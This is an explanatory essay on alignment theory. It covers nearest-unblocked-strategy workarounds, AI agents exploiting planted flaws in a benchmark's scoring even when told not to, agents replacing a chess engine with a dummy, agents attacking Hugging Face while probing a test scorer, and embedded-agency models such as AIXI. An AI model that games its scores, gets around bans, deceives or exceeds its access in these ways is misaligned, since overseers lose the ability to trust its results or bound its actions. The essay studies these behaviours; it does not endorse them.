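Even a system without any lasting goal can produce a plan to gather resources. In the thought experiment of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a user asks a language model for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model answers with a short program that would repeatedly ask the model for ideas and carry out each one. The model doesn't want paperclips, but its training made it good at finding effective answers, and a program that pursues the user's goal is an effective answer. Although the scenario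 is hypothetical, it makes clear that a model's lack of desires is weak reassurance.

### Getting around obstacles

Say the courier's fastest route takes 20 minutes and goes down a street past a school. An alley behind the school takes 21 minutes, cutting through the school car park takes 22, and the ring road takes 30. The company worries about the children and bans the street. The courier switches to the alley, where there are also children. If the company bans the alley too, the courier will use the car park.

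The courier does this without being defiant, because options similar to the banned one tend to share whatever made it score well. A search that loses its best option therefore often picks a similar one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI system that has the goal of making people happy. When its programmers find it planning to give people heroin, they penalise that, and it plans to use cocaine instead. They then penalise a list of drugs, and it starts looking for a new drug that isn't on the list.

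The pattern depends on a rich set of options. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a designer who wants to keep a program out of the centre can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square is equivalent to it. The pattern also depends on a goal that omits something the designer cares about. If the company could make the courier's utility function count the danger to children correctly, that one change would deal with the street, the alley and the car park.

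Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the page that competent people are unlikely to build a system that maximises one thing and then patch it with penalties, because the design looks doomed from the start. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced systems will search for a maximum over a rich set of options at all. Christiano's objection is a prediction about what people will build, and doesn't dispute the mechanism itself. The mechanism has operated in at least one old program. A reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points to Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which several times found nearby strategies in a naval wargame after the rules changed.

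### Predicting and influencing other agents

Other agents matter to a standard agent because its results depend on what they do. For example, a courier might have to choose between a wide road that always takes 50 minutes and a narrow road that takes 40 minutes, or 70 if a rival uses it at the same time. If the rival takes the narrow road with probability p, the courier's average time there is 40 + 30p minutes, so the narrow road is faster on average only if p is below one third.

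The courier can also try to change p. The two could agree to take turns on the narrow road, which gives each of them an average of 45 minutes. Or the courier could lie that the narrow road has flooded and use it alone, making the trip in 40 minutes. Suppose the rival finds out that evening and takes the narrow road every day from then on. Over ten days, the courier would spend 40 + 9 × 50 = 490 minutes, compared with 450 if they took turns. Honesty saves time here, but only because of the nine days after the lie. If the rival would never find out, lying every day would reduce the total to 400 minutes.

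A courier whose utility function counted the rival's minutes equally with its own would gain nothing by lying, because the two trips take 90 minutes in total whichever courier has the narrow road. This is why Yudkowsky makes the choice between coordinating, manipulating and hindering depend on the agent's goals, while the ability to predict people is the same in each case.

### Penalties and rewards

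A speeding fine is one more consequence for the courier to weigh, so its effect depends on the numbers. Let each minute be worth £1 to the courier, and suppose that speeding saves 10 minutes on a road with one camera. The camera is on one day in five, and the fine is £40. Slowing down just for the camera gives back 3 of the minutes saved. Compared with a legal trip, the options are worth

obey the limit: £0
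speed all the way: 10 − 0.2 × 40 = £2
speed, but slow down at the camera: 10 − 3 = £7.

The courier should slow down only at the camera. A £60 fine would make speeding all the way worse than obeying (10 − 12 = −£2), but slowing down only at the camera would still be worth £7. The police would do better to measure average speed over the whole road, because slowing down at one point would then no longer help. A £60 fine would then make obeying the best choice, but with a £40 fine speeding would still be better.

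Rewards have the same weakness. If the company pays £1 for every parcel that the scanner marks as delivered, a courier can scan parcels in the van and collect the money before delivering anything. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the chance of a complaint and how the company would respond. The company may never have thought of this, but a search over actions and their consequences can still find it.

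If designers write a penalty for speeding into the agent's utility function instead of imposing a fine, speeding has low utility whether or not a camera sees it, so the agent has no reason to hide it. The agent could still look for behavior just outside the designers' definition of speeding.

### How often AI agents exploit a flawed score

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents take shortcuts of this kind. The agents were language models that could write and run code. Each got a table of data and had to write a program that predicted one column from the others, aiming to score as high as possible on a public test. The researchers planted a flaw in that test and kept a second test, without the flaw, hidden from the agents. A program that has learned a real pattern should do about equally well on both.

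In one task, each row came from a source such as a user or a device. The number to predict was a learnable pattern plus a random offset for that source and some noise. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could recover a source's offset by looking up its earlier values. This fails on the hidden test because the sources there are new. In another task, rows in the public test had near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the last task, the answers were coin flips, so an agent could score reliably above 50 per cent only by fitting the public answers.

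Seven agents each faced 180 versions, half of which included a rule against such shortcuts in the instructions. Two language models judged the results and classed 57.1 per cent of runs as exploiting the flaw. Kimi K2.5, which logged no experiments in more than half its runs, had the lowest rate (20.8 per cent), and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest (76.1 per cent). The overall rate was higher on the task with repeated sources (82.5 per cent) than on the coin flips (16.3 per cent). The rule lowered the overall rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4.

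The runs with the rule are harder to excuse than those without it, where one could argue that the agents did what the researchers asked by maximising the public score. Six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method in the large majority of their exploiting runs, so ignorance doesn't explain much. The judges belonged to model families that were also being tested, but a judge from an outside family gave a similar figure, 59.5 per cent.

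The 57.1 per cent rate, however, comes from tasks with planted opportunities to cheat. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, only 38 of 2,912 trials contained an attempt to exploit the grading. The grader used its own clean copy of the code, so tampering never raised a score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0 for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate seems to depend heavily on the opportunities a task offers. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent cheated on a mathematics test, but agents cheated in most runs of a different task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also reports that a model's rate in one setting doesn't predict its rate in another. Agents that choose by expected consequences would exploit tasks more often when they benefit from doing so, but habits from training that only some tasks trigger could produce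 the same pattern.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond a test they were taking and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at METR and Redwood Research, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, not stealing answer keys.

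### Thermostats, rats, chess programs and companies

*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat fails this test. It seems to respond to obstacles, since it keeps the heater running when someone opens a window, but if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold, making the room colder. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because designers who knew about the swap would have built the thermostat differently. Most policies from reinforcement learning also fail once training has ended and the policy no longer changes.

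In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) similarly distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. He says current agents built on large language models generate policies, because they can work out a course of action for a goal they have not been given before.

A rat that avoids a corner where it once got shocks is responding to a penalty, but perhaps without planning. Arbital describes a rat that has learned a maze as repeating a policy that led to food in the past, and the shocks may simply have suppressed the habit of entering the corner. To test this, an experimenter could put food in the corner and add a ledge that leads to it above the electrified floor. A rat that plans would use the ledge once it understood where it led, whereas a rat with only the habit would have to discover by accident that the ledge was safe. If the experimenter only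 turned off the shocks, both rats might keep avoiding the corner and never find out, like the courier who never tries road A.

A chess program has most of the economic properties within its game. It divides its clock time between moves, predicts its opponent's replies and finds another line of attack when a piece blocks the first. It can only make legal moves, so it can't bribe the opponent. An AI agent with access to the computer that runs the game has more options. Prasad and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which agents replaced the opposing chess engine with a dummy.

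Companies are the hardest case. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* observes that they can model people realistically, try to deceive them and plan across many domains, because they consist of people who can. But those people don't all want the same thing. An executive who fears prosecution may turn down a plan that would make the company money, in which case the threat of a fine or prison has influenced the executive's plan more than the company's. Companies also persist in mistakes that outsiders can see, which is why a share price often jumps when a company fires its chief executive. Companies therefore have the economic properties only in part, and a small firm with one owner fits them better than a large one whose departments disagree.

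### Homo economicus and the market

*Homo economicus* is the idealised person of economic theory, who has consistent and usually selfish preferences and always chooses what satisfies them best. The standard agent also weighs costs and benefits, but it has limited computation, so it can overlook the third district. Its utility function can also be about anything. The hospital administrator doesn't value money for its own sake and is still an economic agent in Yudkowsky's sense.

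The agent also doesn't need a market. A castaway with nobody to trade with still allocates scarce time when dividing the day between fishing and mending a shelter. Conversely, Foster lists an automated trading program, which follows strategies that analysts have written, among the systems that only execute a policy. It may trade all day without searching for another strategy when its own stops working.

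## Agents that are part of the world they act in

So far, events in the world could affect the courier's fuel, money and working hours, but not the courier's thinking. From here on, the courier is a program running on a computer in the van. If the van goes into deep water on road A, the water will ruin the computer as well as the parcel. Yudkowsky's naturalistic properties describe an agent in this position.

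The computer is made of the same kind of matter as the parcels, so heat, water and thieves affect both. The program's actions can change its own machinery. For example, driving through a hedge may scratch the camera, and a rough track may shake a memory chip loose. The program could also rent computers in a data centre, or write a second program to take over at night. Some of its computation would then happen in the data centre and some in the van, and if the radio link failed, each part might keep running without the other. A reader of Yudkowsky's list wondered whether a beehive counts as an agent; if so, it is a naturalistic agent with thousands of bodies.

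An agent that is part of the world may not believe that it is. The approximation of AIXI that learned Pac-Man in 2011 ran on an ordinary computer that anyone could have unplugged, but its models covered only its moves, observations and rewards, so it reasoned as if it were outside the world.

### The Cartesian boundary

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He may not know which game it is, but he can hold every possible game in his head. He never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't part of the game.

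Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a full model of it. Her own decision is one of the facts about that world, and the things that can break other objects can also break her.

Like Alexei, AIXI is separated from its world by a boundary. Its sensors and motors are on the world's side, so they can still go wrong. A program in its prior can output dark images after AIXI covers the camera, or represent wheels that stop responding after a crash. But every program in the prior takes AIXI's actions as input, so none can represent a change in how AIXI chooses them. AIXI therefore plans as if it will keep choosing the best action until the end of its life.

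The usual illustration of the danger is an anvil. Suppose AIXI controls the van and an anvil sits on a shelf above its computer. Pushing the anvil off makes room for another parcel and immediately gives a reward of 1. If AIXI leaves the anvil alone, it expects a total reward of 20 over the rest of its life. Under one hypothesis, pushing the anvil off changes nothing else, so AIXI gets 21. Under another, all rewards stop after the first, so it gets 1. Both fit the past equally well, because the anvil has never fallen. AIXI pushes it off if it gives the second hypothesis a probability below 5 per cent.

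If AIXI has watched anvils crush other computers, then with luck a simple program that explains what it saw will also predict that the rewards will stop. But AIXI can reach this conclusion only by analogy. The danger is obvious to a mechanic looking into the van because he knows that the computer below the shelf is doing the choosing, and AIXI has no hypothesis under which that is true. It also can't learn from the accident, because the accident would destroy the computer. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), warn that an agent may take great risks if it doesn't recognise that something outside could alter its computer or memory.

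### Why more computing power doesn't help

AIXI has unlimited computation, but none of its hypotheses contains AIXI, because they are all computable environments and AIXI is uncomputable. Adding environments that can solve the halting problem to its prior doesn't fix this. An agent that planned over all of those would need more computing power than any of them has, so the enlarged prior wouldn't contain that agent either, and the same problem recurs with each further enlargement of this kind.

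Computable agents have trouble with self-reference too. Suppose two couriers run the same program, and each simulates the other before deciding whether to take the narrow road. Each simulated courier must then simulate the other in turn, so the simulations never end and neither courier reaches a decision, however fast their computers are.

In another example from Demski and Garrabrant, someone tries to draw an accurate map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will read the map and build the road somewhere else. No map can be right, because the map is part of the world it describes and changes that world.

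In "Embedded Agency", Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because it works by being much bigger than the world it has to learn about. They would welcome a theory of embedded agents that nobody could run, if it explained how such agents should reason. The theorems about AIXI's actions also assume that its prior includes the true environment, and nobody knows how well it would act if the prior didn't.

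### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

The most direct fix is to have the hypotheses predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter define such an agent, joint AIXI, in their 2025 paper on embeddedness failures. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole record of alternating actions and percepts, as if a single program had generated all of it. Joint AIXI then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under that model. It treats its own actions as evidence, since each one adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted it.

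Researchers had usually assumed that this agent would fail, but hadn't proved it. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that a person would quickly figure out. The agent chooses 0 or 1, receives that number as its reward, and observes nothing else.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some endless sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the correct reward. Again and again, the probability it gives to that reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. The probability it gives to the whole record of rewards is the product of these individual probabilities, so it shrinks to zero. If the shortfall were 10 per cent, a hundred such occasions would bring the product down to about 0.00003. Ordinary AIXI can't do this badly, because the probability it gives to the whole record never falls below the echo program's weight in its prior.

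A fix called normalisation helps. Some programs in Solomonoff's prior stop printing, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the record ends. Suppose joint AIXI gives the correct reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, leaving 0.39 for the end of the record. Normalisation divides the first two numbers by their sum, which raises the probability of the correct reward to about 0.98.

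With this change, joint AIXI's predictions converge on the truth in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. The flood gauge isn't deterministic, since it sometimes gives false alarms. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to such cases, but the question is open.

The proof of failure depends on an adversary choosing the actions. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and might never produce one of the action sequences that cause the failure. Those sequences must be uncomputable, but that doesn't rule them out, because joint AIXI's policy is also uncomputable. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

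### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI's prior contains no hypothesis that describes joint AIXI's own policy. A reflective oracle makes it possible to include one. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Normally, a program that can consult an oracle is more powerful than an ordinary program, and the oracle can't answer every question about such programs. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a reflective oracle, which can answer questions about programs that consult it. Each question is whether the probability that some program prints 1 is greater than a given number.

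The road builders show why this isn't a contradiction. Suppose they ask the oracle whether they will build on the left with a probability above 1/2. If it answers yes, they build on the right, and if it answers no, they build on the left. The probability can't be above 1/2, because the oracle would then have to answer yes and the builders would certainly go right. It can't be below 1/2 either, because the oracle would have to answer no and they would certainly go left. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, where the oracle may answer at random, and it has to answer yes half the time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives the same value for a machine built to contradict the oracle.

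Reflective AIXI has a prior over all environments that a machine with such an oracle can compute. The agent needs only the same oracle to choose its actions, so its prior includes environments that contain other reflective AIXIs. Game theorists say that an agent's prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives some probability to how the other players actually behave. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, gives such a prior for agents of this kind. The paper also proves that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a real computer could approach its answers. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no one has shown as good a result for exact AIXI.

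The approach still assumes unlimited processing power, so, as MIRI notes, the agent is logically omniscient. Wyeth and Hutter add that it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. The oracle is also somewhat arbitrary, because when a machine runs forever without printing anything, the oracle can assign the missing probability to either answer.

Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness, but Meulemans and colleagues class it as decoupled because it has beliefs about its environment but treats its own policy as something separate. The anvil example supports their view. Reflective AIXI can believe that the computer under the shelf runs a reflective AIXI, but it still plans as if it will go on choosing after the anvil falls.

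### Planning with a model of oneself

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about both its environment and its own policy. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes it as a way to approximate AIXI without searching through every sequence of actions. Self-AIXI compares the actions available now and uses a model of its own behaviour to predict what it will do afterwards. As it learns that it keeps choosing the best next step, it can predict those choices, which in effect lets it look two steps ahead, then three, and so on.

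This can go wrong if the agent underestimates itself. Suppose it has two turns left. It can pick up a coin worth 1 on each turn, or spend the first turn fetching a key and the second opening a box worth 10. If it thinks that it would open the box with probability q after fetching the key, and otherwise pick up a coin, then fetching the key is worth

10q + (1 − q) = 1 + 9q.

Two coins are worth 2, so the agent fetches the key only if q is above 1/9. If it had the key, it would certainly open the box. But if the game repeats and q starts too low, the agent never fetches the key and never learns that it would have opened the box.

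Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI, but only under assumptions that exclude cases like this. They conjectured that the most doubtful assumption holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this conjecture using a dogmatic prior like the one Leike and Hutter built for AIXI. They showed that an agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead can fail to find its best policy, even if its hypotheses include the truth. Kim and Lee had Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction of the time, which let them prove that it eventually gets close to the best achievable reward. Random action would lead the agent to try the anvil as well as the key.

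Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about its environment, updating the first only on its actions and the second only on its percepts. So if another van runs the same program, Self-AIXI can't use its own choice of road to predict the other van's.

### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring put the whole agent into the environment, in two stages. In the first stage, the environment holds the agent's code and memory and can rewrite both. At each step the agent proposes the code to run next, and the environment determines which code runs. Such an agent can predict that engineers will update its software next week, which neither AIXI nor AIXItl can do even in principle. But a machine with unlimited computing power, outside the environment, still runs the code.

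In the second stage, the environment runs the code too. A designer chooses only the agent's initial program, π₁, which can be at most l bits long:

π₁* = argmax(π₁ of at most l bits) V(π₁).

V(π₁) is the expected total utility of everything that follows, according to the designer's beliefs about the environment. This resembles Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality, but without a separate machine M, because the computer is now part of the environment. Another difference is that the length limit applies only at the start. After that, the environment determines how much the agent can grow or compute.

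Orseau and Ring give an example in Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, with a small pattern inside that they call its heart. Utility is 1 for every step in which the heart survives, so the best initial program is the one that keeps the heart alive longest on average. Patterns called gliders cross the grid and can destroy the heart, so the program may need to detect and avoid them.

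A program that drops an anvil on its own computer gets a low score, so the designer chooses a different one. The chosen program might understand that it runs on a computer, or it might just have a reflex that makes it avoid the anvil.

The drawback is that the designer does all the difficult reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant object that the definition relies on something like a superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside, which an embedded agent cannot do. Wyeth and Hutter think the model makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring admit that we know too little about our own universe to solve their equation, and that the programmers are part of the environment too. They also note that no agent can do well in every environment if the environment can read its code, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent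 a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

### Beliefs about whole universes

In a November 2025 paper, Meulemans and colleagues return to an agent that does its own reasoning. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe", a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates on both, so its actions can be evidence about the rest of the world.

This matters most when the world contains similar agents. Suppose two vans run the same program and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If an agent thinks that the other van will make the same choice as it does with probability p, then on average

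cooperating brings 3p
defecting brings p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

Cooperating is better if p is above 5/7. For two exact copies in the same situation, p should be close to 1, so they cooperate. Causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, counts only what an action brings about. Neither van's choice affects the other's, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential view because an embedded agent's decision is an event within the universe, not an intervention from outside it.

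A preference for simple hypotheses favours universes that contain similar agents. If an agent's code takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits, but describing an agent and its copy takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every Solomonoff prior links some agents and environments in this way, whichever universal machine it uses.

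An agent can use either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, to ensure that its hypotheses include the universe it is in. The inductor answers questions about its own predictions, such as whether it gives the next digit a probability above 0.7 of being a 1. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't take the probability that a machine never answers and assign it to some arbitrary answer. However, all the agents that use it must have the same prior, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per action, which rules out optimal planning over an infinite future. Both approaches assume unlimited computation.

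Whether such an agent avoids the anvil depends on how it plans. Suppose that, if it pushed the anvil off, it would divide its belief between two universes. In the first, to which it assigns a probability of 0.9, the anvil crushes the computer, and the record continues with the action "do nothing" and a reward of 0 forever. In the second, to which it assigns the remaining 0.1, the computer is somewhere else and the agent goes on to receive a further reward of 20. The push itself brings a reward of 1 in both.

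The version of the agent that plans most fully considers every action it might take later and ignores its predictions about what it will actually do. One plan it considers is to push the anvil off and then drive on. The agent never drives on in the universe where the computer is crushed, so assuming that it drives on rules out that universe and leaves only the harmless one. The plan therefore seems to be worth 21, compared with 20 for leaving the anvil alone, and the agent pushes the anvil off. Ordinary AIXI would leave the anvil alone if it assigned a probability of 0.9 to the rewards stopping.

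A simpler version looks one step ahead and uses its self-model to predict its later actions, as Self-AIXI does. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to doing nothing after the push, so it values the push at 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 and leaves the anvil alone. But this is also the version that can get stuck by underestimating itself, like the agent that never fetches the key.

Treating actions as evidence can also make dogmatic beliefs worse. AIXI can wrongly believe that the world will punish it for leaving road B. An embedded agent can also believe that leaving road B is itself a sign that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, there is a set of beliefs under which that policy looks best and an agent following it never sees evidence against those beliefs.

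### Choosing between five dollars and ten

An agent that understands its own workings may be able to predict its choice before making it, which causes trouble even in the easiest decisions. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code, wants as much money as possible, and can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $10. To work out how likely a given result would be if it took the $5, it would normally divide the probability of taking the $5 and getting that result by the probability of taking the $5. Both probabilities are zero, so the answer is undefined.

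Using logical proofs instead of probabilities can produce a worse result. Suppose the agent looks for a proof of how much each note would bring. It takes the $5 note if it proves that the $5 brings more, and otherwise takes the $10. Now consider the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

If this statement had a proof, the agent would find it, given enough time, and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent wouldn't have taken the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove this about a statement, one can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

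No sensible person would do this, and Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to fail in exactly this way. The example matters because it shows that nobody has a general account of what "if I did the other thing" means for an agent that is part of the world.

An agent avoids dividing by zero if it is a little uncertain about its own actions, and Meulemans and colleagues require their agents to be. But this uncertainty doesn't guarantee sensible expectations. Suppose the courier always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect a right turn to end badly, because a damaged courier would probably crash, so it will keep turning left for a bad reason.

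Occasional random actions would show the courier that turning right is safe, provided it can't predict when they will happen. Even then, the lesson may not apply to deliberate actions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an excellent judge of character interviewing someone for a job as a security guard. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but the interviewer would reject an applicant who planned to steal regularly.

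### Models, goals and parts

Choosing well is one of four groups of problems in *Embedded Agency*. Another is how an agent can hold a useful model of a world much larger than itself. Emmy has to reason about tables and roads most of the time and about finer details only when they matter, and her coarse and detailed models may contradict each other. A better theory might also leave out the things her goal refers to. For example, if the courier's goal refers to "the customer" but its improved physics describes only particles, the courier has to work out which particles make up the customer.

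The agent also has to find itself in its model of the world. MIRI suggests that an agent might connect what it knows by introspection to its theory of the universe with a "bridging hypothesis", a hypothesis about which physical thing its thoughts correspond to. For the courier, that could be the computer under the shelf. MIRI is unsure whether this is the right structure, and doubts that babies learn this way.

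A third group of problems concerns whether an agent can trust the more capable agents it builds or turns into. The fourth concerns conflicts inside a single agent. Suppose the courier gives one of its routines the sole task of saving fuel. The routine's best plan is to leave the van in the depot, and if it is clever enough, it may present that plan as a way to deliver more parcels. The courier might also create such a routine by accident. If the courier searches a large enough set of programs for one that plans good routes, it may find a program that runs its own search, for a goal that only happened to match good routes during the courier's search.

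## Why powerful agents are expected to fit the description

Alignment theorists can use the standard agent to reason about future AI systems only if those systems will resemble it. Yudkowsky argues on two Arbital pages that powerful ones will, and his argument has three premises:

1. An agent with incoherent beliefs or preferences will sometimes act in ways that are worse by its own lights.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes such behaviour wherever removing it is cheap.
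3. Agents powerful enough to matter will have undergone strong and general optimisation.

Optimisation here means anything that selects for better performance, such as training, the work of programmers, evolution, or an agent's changes to itself. Yudkowsky concludes that people will not be able to predict any specific, large incoherence in a powerful agent.

The conclusion is about how the agent looks to us. A grandmaster's judgements of different chess positions may well contradict one another, but a beginner can't say in advance which contradiction will lose the grandmaster the next game. Yudkowsky also grants that the argument may not apply to some designs.

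### How incoherence costs money

Arbital illustrates the first premise with a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. The traveller starts in Berkeley and takes taxis to San Francisco, then San Jose, then back to Berkeley, paying $50 for each ride. Staying in Berkeley would have saved the traveller $150. No utility function fits these preferences, because Berkeley's utility would have to be lower than San Francisco's, which is lower than San Jose's, which is lower than Berkeley's.

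The traveller loses the full $150 only by failing to look ahead. Suppose the traveller knows there will be exactly three offers. Once in San Jose, the traveller would accept the last ride, so taking the second ride means ending up in Berkeley with $100 less. The traveller would rather stay in San Francisco, so they stop after one ride. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore sets a stricter standard for showing that a preference is irrational. One has to show that an otherwise rational agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face.

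Yudkowsky's other example comes from the Allais paradox, an old puzzle about gambles. In his simplified version, people face one of two choices:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 10% chance of $1 million | 9% chance of $5 million |

Most people pick A in the first choice and B in the second. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0, of $1 million be 1, and of $5 million be x. Picking A in the first choice requires 1 to be more than 0.9x, so x must be below 10/9. Picking B in the second requires 0.09x to be more than 0.1, so x must be above 10/9, and no value of x meets both conditions.

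An agent with these preferences can lose money when a switch determines which option it gets. Suppose the agent faces the second choice, and two ten-sided dice will produce a number from 00 to 99. Option A pays on 90 to 99 and option B on 91 to 99. The switch is set to A, but the agent prefers B, so it pays one cent to move the switch. The first die gives the tens digit, and it comes up 9. Option A would now pay $1 million for certain, while B would pay $5 million with a probability of 90 per cent. This is the first choice in the table, where the agent prefers A, so it pays another cent to move the switch back.

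The agent has paid two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the first die had shown any other digit, neither option would have paid anything and the agent would have wasted one cent. So the agent would have done better to leave the switch alone, whatever the dice showed. As with the taxis, an agent that foresaw its second payment could refuse to make the first.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

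The conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern put on preferences settle exactly which ones a utility function can represent. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For the courier, road A is a lottery between a short trip and a long one. The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
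- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a chance p of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance p of Y, and otherwise Z. This holds for any Z and any p between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

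An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

X is at least as good as Y exactly when the expected value of u under X is at least as high as under Y.

The traveller violates transitivity. The usual answers to the Allais gambles violate independence, because the second choice is the first one with a 90 per cent chance of nothing mixed into both options. (Ten per cent of 90 per cent is 9 per cent.)

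The theorem itself is not about losing money. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, says that people in AI safety have overlooked this for about fifteen years. They often cite theorems as proof that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. Savage's theorem derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, but it isn't about losses either. Dutch book arguments are about losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

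The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied to Thornley with a theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and nobody can make money overall by taking it on a round trip. If the agent would pay to move from a first world to a second, and from the second to a third, then it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Otherwise someone could profit by taking it around the loop. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles of strict preference, which is less than the transitivity that von Neumann and Morgenstern need. In the end, the two agreed about the mathematics and differed mainly over whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

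### Preferences with gaps

Thornley thinks completeness is the axiom an advanced agent could most easily do without. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But many people would still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg with a dollar would have more utility than the album.

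A gap in an agent's preferences permits trades that lose money but doesn't require the agent to make them. Someone with no preference between the album and the egg, with or without an extra dollar, might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Thornley's agent avoids this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses to swap the album for the egg alone.

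Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump that depends on gaps, and that following it never means acting against a preference. The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. A bounded agent often won't know which trades are coming, but if it loses a dollar as a result, Thornley would blame its ignorance, not its preferences. The policy also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down.

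The gap matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume completeness. Philosophers disagree about how safe an agent with incomplete preferences can be. Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, holds that such an agent is already open to money pumps. He also argues that if it follows the plausible rule of never dispreferring an option that can't turn out worse, it will violate transitivity. Whether the agent is open to money pumps depends largely on whether that means its preferences permit the bad swaps or that it will make them. An agent that follows Thornley's policy won't make the swaps, though its preferences still permit them.

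Continuity is also hard to defend by pointing to losses. Suppose the courier prefers road A to road B but won't accept any risk of drowning, however small, to use road A. The philosopher Adam Bales notes that such an agent will pay the same price, say one penny, to avoid the risk whether it is one in ten, one in a million or one in a trillion. Each penny buys a little safety, so the agent hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss, even if paying may look foolish.

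These objections refute the claim that avoiding losses logically forces an agent to maximise expected utility. They weaken Yudkowsky's conclusion less, because he already names harmless incoherence as a possible loophole. If some kind of incoherence never leaves the agent worse off, the agent has no reason to use any computation to remove it. Preferential gaps seem to be incoherence of this kind if the agent follows Thornley's policy. An observer who saw the agent keep the album might conclude that it preferred the album.

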